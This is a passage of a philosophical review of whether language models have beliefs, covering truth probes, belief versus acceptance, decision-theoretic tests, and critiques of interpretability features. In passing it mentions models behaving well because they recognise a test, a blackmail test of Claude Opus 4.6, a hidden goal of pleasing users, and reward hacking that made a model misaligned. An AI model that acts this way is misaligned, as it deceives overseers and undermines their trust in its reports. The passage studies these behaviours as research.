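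Reports of confidence are closer to what a log would have to contain. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how strongly they favoured a single answer. A model that would almost always call Sydney the capital of Australia would therefore tend to report high confidence. Its report wouldn't warn of the error, but it may accurately reflect what the model takes to be true. An outsider could learn the same thing from the probabilities the model gives to the available answers, using about as much computation, so the report wouldn't count as introspection by Song and colleagues' standard.

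## Should belief be studied through behaviour, or not at all?

Researchers who can't rely on a model's reports about itself can still study its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that they should do this before searching inside the model. They object to a common procedure in which researchers list what a belief does, find an internal state that does those things, and conclude that the state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are one such list.

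### Believing and accepting

A state could do well on such a list and still not be a belief, because it could be an acceptance. Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, use "acceptance" to mean treating a proposition as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A traveller who believes the last train from Oslo leaves at 23:10 might accept that it leaves at 23:00, and plan the evening accordingly, because missing it would mean a night at the station.

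Acceptances guide action, occur on every subject and have to fit together to some degree, so use, uniformity and coherence don't distinguish them from beliefs. Accuracy doesn't help much either, since most of what people accept is also true. Philosophers distinguish the two by saying that beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances also respond to what is at stake. Researchers usually train and test truth probes on plain statements with nothing at stake, where the two states look alike. Friedman and Duede add that some philosophers think beliefs themselves come in fragments, with different contexts bringing out different ones. If so, a probe tested in one context would find only one fragment.

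Friedman and Duede are right about how researchers have mostly tested probes, but the fault lies in the test data. Researchers can read the same probe while the stakes change. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that somebody might build a suitable data set, though they consider that a research task in itself.

### An experiment with evidence and stakes

One version could use several hundred propositions about invented museums, shops and ferries, such as "The museum in Oslo is open on Mondays". For each proposition, the prompt gives either weak evidence (an old guidebook) or strong evidence (a notice the museum posted this morning). It also describes a user who either lives across the street or is about to fly in from Japan for one day to see the museum. All four prompts end with the same statement, and a truth probe trained on unrelated sentences is applied to the activations there.

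| What the probe has found | Evidence gets stronger | Stakes get higher |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Reading rises | Reading stays the same |
| Acceptance | Reading may rise | Reading falls, because the model stops treating the matter as settled |

The model's advice alone couldn't settle the question, because a model whose belief stayed the same should also become more careful. Say it has a credence of 0.8 that the museum is open, a visit is worth 10, and finding the museum closed costs the neighbour 5 and the visitor from Japan 60. The expected value of going without checking is then:

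neighbour: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

visitor: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

The model should tell the neighbour to go and the visitor to phone first, with the same credence in both cases that the museum is open. Researchers could also offer the model a small side bet on whether the museum is open, with the same prize whoever the user is. A belief should guide this bet in the same way for both users.

The high-stakes prompts also contain different words, and the probe might react to those. To test this, control prompts could have the same visitor fly in from Japan for a wedding, with no interest in the museum. Researchers could also steer the state towards "false". If the state is a belief, the model should become more cautious with both users and less willing to take the bet. If only the travel advice changes, acceptance is the better description.

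### What behaviour-first research would look like

Friedman and Duede take their approach from a 2017 article on neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would discover flight. The article's more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark with an electric field. Scientists had studied its responses by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After observing how it hunts, they realised that such wide signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

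A language model's environment, in Friedman and Duede's view, is the conversation. They propose varying four parts of it:

- the training and standing instructions that shape the model
- the kind of prompt, such as a request, a challenge or an attempt to persuade
- the tools the model can use
- how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on, and what that contains

They also want severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Another quiz about capital cities isn't a severe test of belief, because a model that merely accepted the answers would pass it too.

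One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, in which models said whether single-use plastics should be banned and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated such questions or read about them, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted accordingly. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this without saying that the models have beliefs, and a developer who worries about long conversations can still use the result. But it doesn't show whether the models were persuaded, which would be belief, or were only going along with the conversation, which would be acceptance.

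Their other example is made-up answers, which Sui, Duede and colleagues found to be measurably more story-like than accurate ones. A user could therefore check story-like answers more carefully. This is easy and needs no access to activations, but it doesn't show whether the model takes a made-up answer to be true.

Behaviour is least informative when a model has a reason to control it. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Friedman and Duede accept that behavioural studies must allow for such strategies. Internal evidence is most useful in cases like the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6, where two explanations predict the same behaviour. Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon interpretability, but they deny that it is the only way to study belief, or even the main one. The electric fish example supports dividing the work between the two methods, since scientists learned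 which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt, and then discovered a mechanism inside the fish.

### When behaviour has no stable pattern

Studying belief through behaviour works only if the behaviour forms a pattern. A small change to a prompt can make a model act very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. It is also a problem for researchers who look for inner states, because a representation that guides behaviour after one prompt but not after another hardly functions as a belief.

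They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one session need not care about the poem written in another. That explains differences between sessions, but not why two wordings of the same question get opposite answers within a session. The other reply is that the model has a stable hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its beliefs could then be stable while its statements vary. If so, the model's internal marking of a statement as true should stay the same when its answer changes, which researchers can check with a probe. In Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument about consciousness, the marking changed with the side the model was speaking for, which counts against this reply in that case.

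Chalmers is less troubled by unstable answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that suggests a false belief. If its answer depends on the prompt, the model may be in what Schwitzgebel calls a state of in-between believing, in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that someone believes something. People are often in such states, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

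A related objection is that models lack beliefs because their weights no longer change after training. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in the prompt. They allow that this reply may apply only to active beliefs, and that what the weights store might not count as belief.

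### Defining belief by choice

Decision theorists have a precise way to get from behaviour to belief. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices are coherent enough, one can derive from them both how probable the person takes things to be and how much they value each outcome. His conditions on choices include these:

- Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
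- If two options have the same result whenever it rains, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that result is.
- Which of two events a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Bets then reveal probabilities. Someone who would rather win 100 kroner if the museum is open than win 100 kroner if a coin lands heads takes "open" to be more probable than "heads". To get a number, imagine a wheel with 100 sectors, and suppose that the person doesn't mind which sector they bet on. If they prefer the museum bet to a bet on 79 sectors, but prefer a bet on 81 sectors to the museum bet, their probability that the museum is open is about 0.8. Savage also assumed that one can always divide the possibilities finely enough for such comparisons. He then proved that there is exactly one probability P, together with a measure of value u, such that the person prefers option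 f to option g whenever

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) · u(g(s))

Here s is a way the world might be, and f(s) is the outcome of option f in that case. (Savage's version also covers infinitely many cases.) On this approach, P is what the person believes, whatever goes on inside them.

The method assumes that the model values a prize equally whichever event it bets on. A model trained to please might prefer to be right about good news. It would then bet on "open" too often and seem more confident than it was.

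In a 2026 blog post, Wilder says it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs if its behaviour is coherent enough for those beliefs to predict what it does next. But a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything, so researchers also need a standard for how a rational agent would behave. Without one, they could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires to the system. For example, a model that sends tourists to a closed museum might believe that the museum is open, or it might believe that the museum is closed and that tourists enjoy visiting closed museums.

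Wilder describes tests by the doctoral student Khurram Yamin in which a model faces one unknown fact and chooses from a short list of actions. If b is the model's belief, s the truth and a the action, then

P(a | b, s) = P(a | b)

Once researchers know a model's belief, also knowing the truth shouldn't help them predict its action. Suppose that, among the cases where a model's credence that a museum is open seems to be 0.7, it recommends a visit in 80 percent of those where the museum really is open and 40 percent of those where it isn't. Its actions then depend on information that the 0.7 figure leaves out, so 0.7 can't be its whole belief. Wilder reports that strong models come "pretty close" to meeting such conditions, and concludes that speaking of beliefs is useful at least for simple tasks like these.

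A model's choices may be incoherent. Suppose it will pay up to 0.70 kroner for a ticket that returns 1 krone if the museum is open, and up to 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 krone if it is closed. It would then pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return 1. No probability fits these prices, so Savage's theorem doesn't apply. People violate Savage's conditions too, so it would be too strict to conclude that the model has no credence. Researchers could instead look for the probability that best fits the prices. Here it is 0.6, which misses each price by 0.10. The larger these errors are, the less researchers can learn about the model from that probability.

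Researchers could also attribute the choices to several believers. Wilder asks whether a model whose personas act in conflicting ways is a platform that simulates many agents or a single agent with incoherent beliefs. There has to be some limit to this division, because if every change of wording could create a new agent, no set of choices would count as incoherent, and the method could no longer show that a model lacks beliefs. A separate persona is worth assuming only if it helps predict further choices.

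Choices could also help researchers who study activations. Hase and colleagues could not say whether a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the word "Norway" or the percentage it writes. Bets would show which number the model acts on, and researchers could then check a probe against that number instead of against the truth.

### The case for dropping belief

Patricia and Paul Churchland reject an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that belief is a good category. In their view, belief and desire belong to folk psychology, an everyday theory of why people do what they do, and this theory may be false. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. Later chemists abandoned the idea rather than finding out what phlogiston really was. Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology has hardly improved since ancient Greece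 and explains very little about sleep, learning or mental illness.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon connected this view with neural networks. Their picture of belief resembles the language of thought hypothesis. Rescorla (2019) explains in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that, on this hypothesis, someone who believes that whales are mammals stands in the right psychological relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Each belief is then a separate item that can have effects by itself. For example, a traveller may believe that Oslo has good museums and that flights there are cheap, but go only because of the belief about museums.

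Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur. No part of it stored any one proposition, because every weight contributed to many answers. They therefore saw no sense in asking which stored proposition had caused a given answer. A second network, trained on the same propositions and one more, had quite different weights, so the two had nothing obvious in common that could be the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human minds work like these networks, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

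Later experiments on language models partly support the 1990 argument. Meng and colleagues' edits left most answers about similar subjects unchanged, which suggests that facts are more separable than in the small network, but some edits of this kind also changed answers about unrelated subjects. Active states seem easier to separate, since Steele and colleagues could switch a model's answer from reality to a character's belief by changing a small part of the activations. The argument therefore seems stronger against stored beliefs than against active ones.

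Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and without any inner sentences. He grants that belief and desire may be crude categories and that AI systems may follow quite different psychological principles from people. He expects researchers to design better categories over time. But he finds it hard to explain either people or AI systems without something close to goals and models of the world. He thinks that at least the connection between beliefs, goals and behaviour should carry over.

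Chalmers concedes a good deal to the Churchlands here. If the new categories turn out to be very different from belief, the Churchlands will have been right that the word "belief" should be replaced. But Chalmers is defending the role that belief plays, and any replacement would also have to play that role.

### Cognitive patterns

Alignment research offers one possible replacement, the cognitive pattern. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary for language models holds the science back, and that a better one would match how training works. Betley quotes an earlier definition of a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". Particular contexts can activate a pattern, as when a cleaning robot has the pattern "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". A pattern's influence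 is how differently the system would have acted without it, and training selects some patterns over others.

Describing a model in terms of patterns that are active in different contexts suits questions about training. Jose and Stastny's model appeared to believe that reward hacking was acceptable, yet it became misaligned when it learned to hack. It is puzzling that a belief should have so little effect, but less so if the pattern active when somebody asks about reward hacking had no influence on another that was active during coding.

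However, the definition is broad enough to include beliefs, since a belief that affects what a model does is also a computation that influences its actions. The two vocabularies therefore don't exclude each other. A cognitive pattern also needn't be true or false. The pattern "when someone asks about Oslo, answer Sweden" fits both a model that is mistaken and a model that is lying. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add what the model takes to be true, which is something very like a belief. Betley judges a vocabulary by whether it helps people understand, predict and align models. By that test, patterns may be better for explaining what training does, and beliefs for distinguishing lies from errors.

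### Are features any more real?

*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) accuses interpretability researchers of reification, which is treating an abstraction as though it were a thing. Its main target is features, so someone who doubts that models have beliefs would still face this criticism if they studied features instead, even though features seem to require fewer assumptions.

Weatherby and colleagues compare interpretability research with early research on IQ. Psychologists gave people many different tests, used factor analysis to summarise the scores in a single number, and took this number to measure a real thing called intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that one can extract such a number from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They regard a sparse autoencoder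 as a modern form of factor analysis, whose results a language model then labels. Some labels are poor. In one experiment, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words".

Other evidence supports part of the charge. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those trained on real models. The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a feature for mathematics tends to split into algebra, geometry and so on as that number grows, and shows that this splitting isn't robust. A general feature can fail to respond in cases it should cover because a more specific one responds instead.

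The comparison with IQ fails when researchers intervene. Anthropic's researchers could turn up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a model, which psychologists couldn't do with the intelligence factor in a person. Weatherby and colleagues see this as a step towards controlling the model rather than interpreting it, and steering alone doesn't prove that a feature's label is right. But Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment was a more specific test. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the features were an arbitrary summary of the activations, swapping them would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the right state.

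Researchers can also find out from the data that they chose the wrong category. Friedman and Duede mention later work on the network that plays Othello, where simple probes of its activations did much better when researchers labelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the labels they had started with.

People within the field have drawn narrower conclusions than Weatherby and colleagues. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defends weaker claims about features but rejects the strong ones. Some researchers have proposed listing every feature in a model and checking whether each is safe, which would require the strong claims. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) recommends keeping autoencoders for discovery, a use that Google DeepMind's team also still favours. A feature used in this way is a hypothesis to test by other means, so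 it does less harm if it turns out to be an artefact.

Truth directions, like features, can be criticised as mere summaries that researchers treat as real things. Subtracting the average activation for any set of sentences from the average for another always gives a direction, whether or not the model distinguishes truth from falsehood. Savage's probabilities similarly summarise choices. Studying features instead of beliefs therefore doesn't avoid reification. In both cases, researchers need a test that a mere summary would probably fail. The Texas features passed such a test, but the early truth probes failed one when Levinstein and Herrmann added the word "not" to sentences.
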